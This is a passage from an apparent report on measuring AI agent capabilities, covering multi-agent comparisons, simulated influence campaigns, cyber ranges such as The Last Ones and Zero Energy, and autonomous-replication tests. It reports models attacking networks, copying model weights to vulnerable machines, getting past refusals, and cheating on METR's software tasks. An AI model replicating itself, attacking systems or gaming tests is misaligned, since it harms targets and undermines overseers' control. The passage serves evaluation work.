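| Planning | 19% | 28% |
| Selection | 26% | 32% |
| Execution | 23% | 30% |

Replacing the planner reduced success the most. For the Haiku comparison, the article's text gives lower figures than its table, but the ranking is the same. In the text, success falls from 29% to 15% when Haiku does the planning.

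The drop from 33% to 19% is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence that planning matters more than execution is weaker, because the difference is only four points and each configuration attempted each task once. If the tasks are treated as independent, that gap is less than two standard errors. But using Haiku for planning gave the lowest score in all six fields, which would be unlikely if planning and execution mattered equally.

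Substitution identifies the component where a better model makes the most difference. That may not be the component that most needs improvement, because substitution does not reveal weaknesses that both models share. If Opus and Haiku were equally poor at choosing tools, swapping one for the other at that step would change nothing, and the test would miss the problem. Cao and Liu found evidence of a large shared weakness when they gave the models a ready-made list of tools and instructions on how work in each field usually proceeds. Opus then completed 55% of the tasks and Haiku 38%, so Haiku with this help did better than Opus without it. This was not a clean test of knowledge, though, because the list came from the specifications of the test tasks and spared the agents the work of searching.

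The losses also can't be added together. Using Haiku lowered the score by 14 points in planning, 7 in selection and 10 in execution, a total of 31, but an agent that used Haiku for everything scored 14%, only 19 points below Opus. The comparison is rough because the all-Haiku agent's decisions were not split in this way, but some overlap is expected because a task that fails from bad planning can't fail again from bad execution. Any estimate of success at a whole job from component scores has to account for this overlap.

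A report could fairly state that, on simulated business tasks, replacing Opus with Haiku reduced success most in the planning role. Claiming that planning is the bottleneck for AI agents would go too far, because other models, tools or instructions might change which role matters most.

### Division of roles

If five agents debate a question and get it right more often than one agent that answers once, the debate may have helped, or five attempts may just be better than one. To find out which, researchers need to give a single agent, or several agents that never communicate, the same resources as the team.

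In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine studies with this problem in mind. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, so the debate appeared to add 4.5 points. But a majority vote over the answers the five agents gave before reading each other's messages was right 74.7% of the time and used fewer resources than the debate.

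Counting agents or calls is not enough to make a comparison equal, because agents in a debate also have to read each other's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent answers that would use as many tokens as a debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where K is the number of agents, T the number of rounds, and r the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The formula assumes that each agent reads only the messages from the previous round. With five agents, three rounds and r at one fifth, the debate makes 15 calls but costs as much as 23 independent answers.

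A comparison can be informative even if the team and the alternative used different amounts of resources. A gain can be credited to teamwork only if the team beats an alternative that used at least as many resources. An alternative that does as well with no more resources is enough to rule out a gain. If the team beats an alternative that used fewer resources, the comparison supports neither conclusion.

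Across the nine studies, the team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them it had no advantage over repeated sampling. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than alternatives that sampled repeatedly or had a matched budget. Where the original researchers had matched a resource, the deficit was only 1.2 points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that these averages do not describe the whole field, since six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.

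Several other comparisons at equal resources favour the single agent. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, Tran and Kiela (2026) limited single agents and teams to the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require linking several facts, and the single agents matched or beat the teams. On coding projects, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) reports that an agent that delegated to equally capable helpers outperformed a lone agent only after spending about four times the average cost of a lone agent's run.

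Teams do help in some cases. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares ten teams of ten with 100 agents working alone. The best team beat the best lone agent on 10 of 12 tasks. On one of the tasks, formalising a piece of mathematics, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0. Matching the number of agents is a looser control than matching the number of tokens, but a gap that wide is hard to dismiss. More coordination was not always better, though. On all four tasks where the researchers also tried one team of 100, that team scored below the best of the ten small teams.

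The kind of task probably explains some of the disagreement. In *When to Use Subagents* (2026), ordinary multi-agent methods did worse than a single agent on command-line and coding tasks, where each step depends on earlier ones. Research and everyday office tasks were easier to divide and suited teams better.

Studies also disagree because they hold different resources equal. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work as an organisation in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists. When they let a single agent write as many tokens as the whole organisation, it recovered about four fifths of the organisation's advantage. But by their estimate, the organisation reached similar scores in about a third of the time, because its members worked in parallel. A buyer with a deadline and a buyer with a fixed budget could reasonably draw opposite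 conclusions from this result, so a report should name the resource it holds equal instead of just saying "equal compute".

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of roles, because a team can also work without them. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect by removing only the instructions that made one agent a planner, one an executor and one a reviewer. Both versions had three agents, the same model and the same limit on calls. Without roles, all three agents usually tried to solve the entire problem, and their first answers were no less accurate.

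The difference appeared after a wrong first answer. On competition mathematics problems with the model gemma-4, the team without roles eventually corrected 61% of its failures, against 22% for the team with roles. The main obstacle was the reviewer, which often did not submit an answer for checking, so the team missed helpful feedback. In a later run on 400 of the problems, Yang and colleagues kept the roles but submitted an answer in every cycle, and the share of failures corrected rose from 20% to 61%. The checker had the correct answers and gave hints, so these figures do not show agents finding their own mistakes unaided. Because the submission rule made such a difference, a report on a team of agents should state which agents may submit work and which see the feedback, as well as what each role is called.

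These comparisons suggest that a team of agents is often no more accurate than a single agent using the same model and the same number of tokens. The team can be faster, though, and may do better on work that divides easily.

### Coordination without autonomy

Agents can coordinate without being autonomous, as when several accounts post together on one person's schedule. Yang and colleagues' three agents coordinated closely, but people had fixed the order in which the agents spoke and how many attempts they could make.

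The same distinction applies to *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which simulated entire influence campaigns on an artificial social network. Each main experiment had 10,000 simulated civilians. In the campaign runs, the researchers added a manager agent and 1,000 agents that it guided to spread the campaign's message. Matched runs had the same civilians without the campaign. Over 13 pairs of runs, the campaigns moved the civilians' average opinion in the intended direction on all three subjects tested, by 0.13, 0.13 and 0.34 points on a ten-point scale.

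These shifts came from a fixed formula that converted a language model's rating of each post's persuasiveness into a change of opinion. The effect of a persuasive post was therefore an assumption of the simulation, and Olejnik and colleagues state that the results do not estimate how persuasive the agents would be with real people.

The design can't show the value of dividing roles either. The comparison runs had no campaign agents, so the shifts combine the effect of adding 1,000 agents with the effect of organising them. Runs with 1,000 unmanaged agents would separate the two. As for autonomy, the manager could revise its guidance during a campaign, but the researchers chose the targets, the permitted actions and the sequence of phases. A larger run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign agents showed that the software works at that size, but the agents were no more independent in that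 run.

The simulation is useful for studying how a coordinated campaign might spread and what traces it might leave. It also shows that software can coordinate thousands of agents within a campaign that people have designed.

### The components in influence campaigns

A malicious AI swarm, in the sense used by Schroeder and colleagues in October 2026, would need all three components at once. They define it by five properties, each of which can be present to a greater or lesser degree:

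- *Multiplicity:* there are several agents or artificial personas.
- *Coordination:* their actions serve a shared campaign objective.
- *Persistence:* they keep identities, memories or roles over time.
- *Adaptation:* they change their behaviour in response to users, platforms or events.
- *Collective agency:* the group shares information, divides tasks and revises its tactics with less continuous human direction than a conventional campaign needs.

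Definitions of "swarm" differ in how much autonomy they require. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) required that a swarm operate "with minimal human oversight" and be able to work across platforms. The newer definition, from 2026, requires only "some degree of operational autonomy". A campaign with regular human direction might therefore count as a swarm under the 2026 definition but not the 2025 one, so a report that uses the word should specify which definition it means.

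Schroeder and colleagues also rank AI-enabled campaigns on a four-level scale. The cases they cite allow known campaigns to be placed roughly on this scale, though they do not do so themselves.

| Level | What happens | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content production | People use models to write, translate or vary messages | Observed: one state-backed campaign published more articles after adopting AI, with no detected loss of credibility |
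| 2. Coordinated synthetic personas | Accounts with distinct identities spread a common message, largely under human direction | Probably observed: a pro-government network on X in Rwanda used AI, though how distinct its personas were is unclear |
| 3. Adaptive multi-agent campaigning | Agents change messages or targets in response to reactions, with less supervision | Parts of it in simulation; no clear case in the real world |
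| 4. Goal-revising swarms | Agents also change intermediate goals and reassign tasks to sustain the campaign | None; Schroeder and colleagues treat this level as speculative |

Some current uses of AI could look like the third level without reaching it. Hackenburg and colleagues note reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Each chatbot adapts to the person it is talking to, but to reach the third level, the agents would also have to use what they learned to change the campaign, for example by targeting a different audience.

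Strong results on persuasion, tool use and coordination would not place a campaign on the third level either, because none of the experiments tested whether agents can obtain accounts, find an audience and keep its attention while a platform tries to remove them. Reach has limited human campaigns too. During a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, according to the 2025 article on swarms, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. More persuasive writing alone would not have brought the content to more people.

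This is one reason to take seriously the view of Schroeder and colleagues that mixed human and AI operations will come first, since people can supply much of what researchers supply in a component test. People can also make up for the models' weaknesses. Language models perform unevenly in many African languages, for example, and a local speaker can correct a message that is grammatical but gets the local politics wrong. The shortage of language data behind this uneven performance also weakens the automated systems that platforms use to detect manipulation, so poor model performance in a language does not necessarily protect its speakers.

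In one form of mixed operation, which Schroeder and colleagues call "cyborg" propaganda, real people choose AI-written messages, edit them and post them from their own accounts. An investigator who looked only for automated accounts would miss the campaign, but it would also be wrong to report an autonomous swarm after finding the AI-written text, because people had decided what to post and where.

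## Testing the whole task from start to finish

Multiplying an agent's scores on each part of a job is usually an unreliable way to forecast its success on the whole job. The multiplication follows a sound rule of probability, but component tests rarely measure the probabilities required.

### Why component scores don't multiply

Suppose a job has n steps and the agent must complete all of them. Its chance of finishing is

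P(finish) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, and every later p is the chance of completing that step *given the state the earlier steps left behind*. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any job of this kind. A component test measures something else, because researchers supply the starting state. In an end-to-end run, the agent inherits whatever it has done so far, which may include a mistaken note or an account it has locked by guessing passwords.

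If the state made no difference, the steps would be independent and we could multiply their scores, as in the earlier example of a ten-step job. An agent with a 95% chance of success at each step would then finish a 32-step task about 19% of the time, and one with a 99% chance would finish about 72% of the time. Other assumptions that are just as plausible give very different results.

| Assumption about a 32-step job | Chance of finishing |
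|---|---|
| Independent steps, 95% each | 19% |
| Independent steps, 99% each | 72% |
| 95% each, with one fresh retry of any failed step | 92% |
| 95% each, with a second, separate 32-step route if the first fails | 35% |
| 90% each in half of the runs and 100% each in the other half | 52% |
| 95% each for 16 steps, then 85% each after an unnoticed mistake | 3% |
| 31 steps that always succeed and one that never does | 0% |

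Apart from the row with 99% steps, a set of component tests could report an average of 95% to 97% in every case.

Retries help most, but only if the agent notices that a step has failed and the second attempt could realistically succeed. An agent that lacks a technique will fail the same way twice, which brings the 92% back down towards 19%. Without retries, more runs succeed if the errors are concentrated in a few runs than if the same average number is spread evenly, because one error is enough to ruin a run.

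### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a 32-step test of this kind. The test, a cyber range called "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines on four subnets. The agent starts inside the network without credentials. It has to find weaknesses, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and take protected data. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

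In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. With only ten runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate is roughly 11% to 60%, so the model might usually fail or might succeed more often than not. A hundred runs with the same proportion of successes would narrow the interval to between 22% and 40%. Running that many need not be expensive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run at about $85 for the older Claude Opus 4.6, so a hundred would cost about $8,500.

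Results on narrower tasks would not have predicted these outcomes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's isolated expert-level tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If each of the range's 32 steps were as hard as one of those tasks, and independent of the others, the model would finish about one run in 48,000, but it finished 2 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 also solved five of the six longest tasks in the same narrow suite on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted a token limit. These six tasks take human experts at least eight hours each, and someone who extrapolated from them would have expected the model to finish the range nearly every time.

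By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs. That alone is weak evidence of improvement, because the uncertainty intervals for 3 and 6 successes in ten overlap widely. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs on a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. AISI's count for GPT-5.5 had risen to 3 of 10, and the May post does not explain the change. Both cases are reasons to report the exact model version and run dates with the score.

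In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, counted four publicly released closed models that had finished The Last Ones. The best two had finished in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to release its weights publicly, finished in 1 of 10. The range no longer distinguishes the strongest models from one another, and AISI has built harder ones, including Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved that range in every completed run.

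### Partial credit and full completion

A model that averages 22 of the 32 steps in a cyberattack completes about 70% of the steps. But an attacker who wants the protected data gets nothing from a run that stops at step 22, though a defender might care a great deal that an intruder got that far. The average and the completion rate therefore measure different things, and neither can be calculated from the other.

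A simple baseline helps compare them. If every step had the same chance of success, p, and the first failure ended the run, the agent would complete p + p² + … + p³² steps on average and finish a fraction p³² of its runs, so each average implies a completion rate.

| Model | Average steps | Completion rate implied by equal steps | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
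| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, July | 28.5 | 80% | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The last row assumes that the published average and the two counts describe the same models. In every row, the models finished less often than they would if every step were equally hard. No single row is strong evidence, since a model with a true rate of 46% would finish three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time. But together the rows fit what we would expect if the end of the attack is harder than the beginning. TechInformed reports that later checkpoints need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so the first 16 steps are less than half of the work.

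The token limit could produce the same pattern. Each run stopped at 100 million tokens, and AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at that point. A run that ran out of tokens at step 28 counts the same in the average as one that got stuck there, although a higher limit might have helped only the first.

Even without a token limit, a stall is hard to interpret. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model with downloadable weights, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped. AISI points out that testers cannot tell from this result whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long operation going. They could find out by setting up the network as it stands after step 11 and starting fresh runs from there. If those runs also stall, the next step is probably too hard for the model, but if they get through, the problem is what the agent carried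 over from the earlier steps.

Stalls also limit what evaluators can learn from a failed run about later steps. In April, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers that stand in front of the control equipment, so the runs provided almost no evidence about whether it could attack the control equipment itself. A component test would have measured that ability better.

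Another weakness of step counts is that they measure progress along only one route. The 32 steps in The Last Ones follow a deliberately placed attack path. An agent that found a shortcut past several steps could reach the data with a low step count, and one that made real progress along an unplanned route might get no credit.

### Isolated challenges, scenarios and real software

Irregular's September 2026 assessment of GPT-6 Astra used three separate suites and also gives results for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

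| Suite | What the model faces | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Challenges | One well-defined skill at a time | Challenges solved at least once | Not given | 20 of 22 |
| CyScenarioBench | A complete operation with many stages | Average success rate | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | Current software and hardware, with no planted flaw | Share solved: easy, medium, hard, elite | 14%, 15%, 17%, 0% | 63%, 30%, 39%, 0% |

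The last column gives two different measures for Astra, so it doesn't show that success falls from 91% on parts to 59% on wholes. The 91% is the share of challenges solved at least once, which rises with the number of attempts. The 59% is an average success rate, which doesn't tend to rise with more attempts but can hide a mixture of scenarios that the model always completes and others that it almost never does. Irregular does not state in the assessment how many attempts each challenge received, so readers can't convert one measure into the other.

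The FrontierCyber percentages differ again because the tasks vary in kind as well as difficulty. Some require the model to discover a new flaw, while others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic configuration. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, and the predictions were imperfect. Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, and Sol's success rate rose slightly with predicted difficulty until the elite challenges.

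Comparing the two models within each suite is safer. Average success on isolated challenges rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in vulnerability research, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. Yet success on complete scenarios more than doubled. Under the chain rule, raising each step's success rate from 93.7% to 97.4% in a job of 20 independent steps raises the completion rate from 27% to 59%. Irregular's scenarios are not 20 independent steps, so this is only an illustration, but it explains why two models can score about the same on a component test near its maximum even when one is far better at the whole job. Evasion was the weakest of the three skills, but it does not seem to have been what limited Sol in most scenarios.

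Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft that describes the scenario suite, distinguishes tests of a single task, of one path through an attack, and of a full campaign with several possible paths. The company maps these paths as an attack tree, a diagram that lists what must be true before the agent can take each action. The tree makes the conditions in the chain rule explicit and lets evaluators record where a run went wrong, such as when the agent chose a bad branch, planned its way into a dead end, or acted on a network state that did not exist.

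Irregular reports that models often perform well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or repair their own errors. It concludes that tests of single tasks "underestimate operational risk", but failures of this kind make such tests overestimate risk, because an agent that has all the skills but cannot combine them is less dangerous than its component scores suggest. The tests can also underestimate risk, for instance when the agent finds an easier route than the testers had in mind. The draft gives no figures for how performance declines over a long run, and Irregular concedes that its tools for measuring this are still coarse.

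Biology provides another example of agents that can do parts of a task but struggle to complete it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes tests of whether agents could design plasmids, the small rings of DNA that genetic engineers use. The agents could find and retrieve the sequences they needed from online databases, even from high-level instructions. But they struggled to produce a complete design, partly because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

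Scoring a whole operation also needs its own method. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* explains that the company had to extend its scoring system for single tasks before applying it to scenarios, because an offensive operation can take an expert weeks or months to complete.

### Splitting up autonomous replication

Some jobs are too dangerous, or too far beyond current models, to test from start to finish. One is autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running. AISI's RepliBench (2025) is the clearest attempt to split this job into parts that evaluators can test safely. It has 20 evaluations. The 11 that AISI tracks over time cover four requirements: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computers to run them on, copying the model onto those computers, and staying on them. The tasks include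 buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these 11 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Their chance of replicating could still be much lower, because replicating requires completing every necessary stage. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. If its chances were instead 90% at two stages and 30% at the other two, the average would still be 60%, but it would complete all four only about 7% of the time. AISI did find that models were uneven in this way. They were best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and keep their access.

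RepliBench also doesn't test whether a model could stay undetected, which it would have to do throughout the entire sequence, not just at one step. The tasks were simplified versions of the real actions, and AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. RepliBench scores measure what a model can do when given the task, not whether it would attempt the task unprompted, and AISI had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

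In May 2026, the AI safety group Palisade Research tested more of the chain in single runs. Agents had to break into another computer on a network and start a working copy of a model and its harness there. Two open-weight Qwen models from Alibaba succeeded in 6% to 33% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 in 81% and GPT-5.4 in 33%. The systems were intentionally vulnerable, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Outside experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about models spreading by themselves.

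Testing replication from start to finish measures the whole task much better than a set of component scores does, and it shows a limit of RepliBench's division into components. RepliBench includes tasks in which a model has to buy computing power and pass identity checks, but an agent that takes over somebody else's machine doesn't need to do either. Failing those tasks would therefore show only that one route was closed to the model, not that it was unable to replicate.

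The 81% refers to Opus 4.6 copying the weights of a Qwen model, which anyone can download, rather than its own. Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, and the test doesn't show whether Opus could obtain them. It does show that Opus can install a working copy of another model on a vulnerable machine.

The difference matters for any forecast of how far the copies would spread. Palisade found that a successful copy can go on to attack a new target, but the attacker is then Qwen, not Opus. If the copy does as well as the Qwen models did in their own tests, and has one attempt, the chance of a second copy is between 6% and 33%. The chance of two successive copies is therefore between about 5% and 27%, whereas applying Opus's 81% success rate to both steps would give about 66%. The success of the second step depends on the state left by the first, which here includes the model doing the work.

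### Reporting an end-to-end result

A useful report puts full completion and partial credit next to each other and gives the conditions in the same place. For the April test of Mythos Preview, it could be as short as this:

> Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026 version) finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs (95% interval 11% to 60%) and completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps, which vary in difficulty. Each run had a limit of 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that limit. The agent started inside the network without credentials and was explicitly told to attack it. The network had no active defenders.

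The statement about starting access shows how much of an attack a finished run covers. A real intruder must first get into the network, but the range starts the agent inside it. An agent that completes The Last Ones has therefore completed the task as AISI defined it, but only part of what most people would call a cyberattack. The report would need to list any help from people during the run separately.

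Most reports give the token budget less prominence than it deserves. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token limits ten to a thousand times higher than usual. Success on several of the benchmarks, including those for cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, kept rising well past the usual limits. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can miss progress from one generation to the next. The paper recommends publishing a curve of success against tokens used instead of a single score.

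A token count is hard to interpret without knowing the harness. In one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, an improved harness used about 13% of the tokens an ordinary one needed to reach the same 25% success rate. A report that gives the token budget but not the harness could therefore misstate the effort the model needed by a factor of seven or eight.

Feedback on an agent's answers is a hint, but it is easy to overlook because testers may not think of it as one. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition, the model learned only that its answer had been saved, and in the other it learned whether the answer was right. Resubmission improved results on all five benchmarks where they studied it, and knowing whether an answer was right helped most on difficult general-knowledge questions and a set of software problems. In the cybersecurity tests, models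 learned whether they had succeeded but not how far they had got. Allowing resubmission with feedback is reasonable for finding the limits of a model's ability, but an agent that signs a contract or sends a payment can't submit it again after learning that it was wrong. A report should therefore state how many submissions the agent had and what it learned after each.

"All attempts" includes the ones that testers discarded. Testers can have good reasons to discard a run, such as a crashed server, and McFadyen and colleagues state that they repeated any run in which a single model call exceeded 90 minutes. But slow or crashed runs may also be the difficult ones. For example, a developer might report eight successes in ten completed runs when five other runs crashed. The success rate is 80% if the crashes had nothing to do with the agent and 53% if the agent caused them all. Readers need to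 know how many runs were discarded and the rule for discarding them.

Finally, testers have to check how the agent succeeded, because an automatic check can count a looked-up answer as a success, as happened in NIST's tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, its estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated attempts to cheat, and it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness. Readers can't tell from a single score how much such choices affected the result, so it is better to publish the score with cheating counted as failure, the score with it counted as success, and the definition of cheating.

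Reading the logs can also change how a result is interpreted when no cheating occurred. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using progress a different model had made in the target system. An automatic check would have recorded a low-cost success. To avoid crediting the model with another model's work, evaluators would need to read the logs or restore the network to its original state before every run.

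## Describing the test setting, from sandbox to real world

A success rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. Engineers who build driverless cars use the term *operational design domain* for the conditions in which a car is meant to drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. On 11 November 2026, for example, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure. A week later, the taxis were still giving more than half a million rides a week on the streets of American cities, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, but an average over all those miles is weak evidence of how the cars handle a closed freeway.

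A claim about an agent needs the same kind of boundary. "The agent can run a shop" or "the model can attack a network" is incomplete without specifying the kind of shop or network, and extending the claim to a different kind requires further evidence.

### Six kinds of setting

| Setting | What it can show | What it leaves out | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Knowledge and single skills, compared on the same items | Taking actions and dealing with the results | Age and source of the questions, whether answers were public, tools allowed |
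| Simulated users | How the agent handles a conversation that changes as it goes | Real people who bargain, lie or lose interest | What plays the users, and what decides their reactions |
| Resettable sandbox | Whether the agent can operate working software, and which changes help | Live permissions, changing websites, effects on outsiders | Permissions, network access, what a reset restores |
| Realistic range | Long chains of actions against deliberate obstacles | Most of the clutter of a real organisation, and often its staff | Defenders, safeguards, starting access, differences from real networks |
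| Bounded live trial | How the agent copes with real people or money, within limits | Other places and customers, rare events | Which parties are real, spending limits, who can stop the agent, what nobody can undo |
| Open operation | Whether the agent copes with conditions that nobody chose for it | A comparison, since there is usually one run | All of the above, with the date of every change to the system |

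Settings lower in the table are more realistic, but they make it harder to learn why an agent succeeded or failed. Researchers can reset a sandbox, change one part of the system and run it again. Cao and Liu did this when they swapped a weaker model into each role, but nobody can rerun the Stockholm café's first summer with a different model.

Benchmarks with fixed questions go out of date. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on a benchmark of known browser-engine flaws, but 39% after OpenAI rebuilt it with flaws from the previous three months. Memory of the old flaws may explain only part of the drop, because the new ones may also have been harder. Either way, the 100% applied only to the original set of flaws. When researchers simulate users, they may build the answer into the simulation. In Olejnik and colleagues' simulated influence campaigns, for instance, the civilians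 changed their opinions by a formula that the researchers had chosen.

In their review, Zhu and Cai write that even well-designed benchmarks in working software tend to miss conditions such as live permissions, changing interfaces, and incidents that appear only over a long period. AISI moved from isolated hacking challenges to cyber ranges for related reasons. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that the challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and that they represented defensive monitoring poorly.

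One test can belong to two rows of the table. An agent might attack a simulated network while it has access to the live internet, so a report should describe each part of the setting instead of just calling it a sandbox or a range.

### Zero Energy and its conditions

AISI's report of 1 December 2026 on Zero Energy is a good example of a qualified result. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its security design. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not plant weaknesses for the models to find.

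The agents' only objective was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, for which they had no login credentials. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caution that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even 12 successes in 12 runs leave some uncertainty about the success rate, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 76% to 100%.

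A fair summary fits in a short paragraph:

With their cyber safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in a small simulated company network in every completed run (11 and 12, respectively), without human help. The network had automated protections and no planted weakness, but no staff to respond to an attack. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

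Each condition changes what the result means, and a headline that drops one makes a different claim.

| Condition dropped | What the headline could become | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | "Anyone can now use Astra to break into a company" | The public version has safeguards that were off in the test |
| No active defenders | "Astra outwits corporate security teams" | There was no team to outwit |
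| Extra starting access | "Astra breaks in from outside" | The models effectively began with a foothold inside |
| Small network without cloud services | "Astra can take over a typical corporate network" | Most organisations rely on cloud services, and real networks have users and old systems |
| Completed runs only | "GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt" | One of its 12 runs did not finish |
| No planted weakness | "Astra passes another hacking exercise" | This understates the result, because the models had to find their own way |

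Speed is also easy to misreport. The title of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The article also gives the median, which was 15.4 hours and $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the median was 42.6 hours and $429. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the range, but as Thesis9 points out, this compares passing a test with building one.

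We don't know how much the safeguards would have changed the result. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get round them. We can't convert this into a failure rate for attacks. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would get past the refusals at least once about 83% of the time, but an attack on a network takes many requests, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts the ones it considers risky. "Safeguards on" can also mean different things, because approved security professionals can get a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses less.

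The absence of defenders could matter a lot or very little, depending on who the defenders would have been. In a 2026 exercise, human testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency attacked two real organisations and got initial access to both. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that a water facility quickly detected and blocked them, while a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. A paper that reports "active defenders" on its range would therefore also need to describe what they watched and how they responded.

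The setup error affected the starting position in every run, so the results can't show how often the models would have succeeded without the error. The models might have found another way in. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

AISI considers the result support for OpenAI's Critical designation, particularly for its attack condition, which requires a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The evidence for novelty is strong. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The evidence for a start-to-finish attack is weaker because of the extra access. It is also debatable whether the target was hardened, since one group of Windows protections was off because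 it worked badly inside the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates.

Some conditions made the task harder for the models. The models had no internet access, and they might have performed better with a better harness, a larger budget or guidance from a person. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The small network gave the models less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

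### Running a shop in simulation and in an office

AI agents have been tested at shopkeeping in more settings than at most other jobs. Andon Labs first built Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic describes Project Vend, an office shop, as the logical next step, a way to see whether the simulated results carried over to the real world. Andon Labs later opened businesses to the public.

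| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulation | Bounded live trial | Open operation |
| Other parties | Simulated suppliers, some of them adversarial; rival agents in one version | Anthropic employees as customers | The public, real suppliers, staff and officials |
| Length | One simulated year per run | About a month at first, then a longer second phase | Open since April 2026 |
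| Results to date | Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in an August 2026 test, $11,182 | A loss, then mostly profitable weeks after several changes | Fewer than ten purchases on most days by November |
| Typical failures | Price-fixing and broken agreements | Giving in to customers, selling below cost | Missed and excessive orders |

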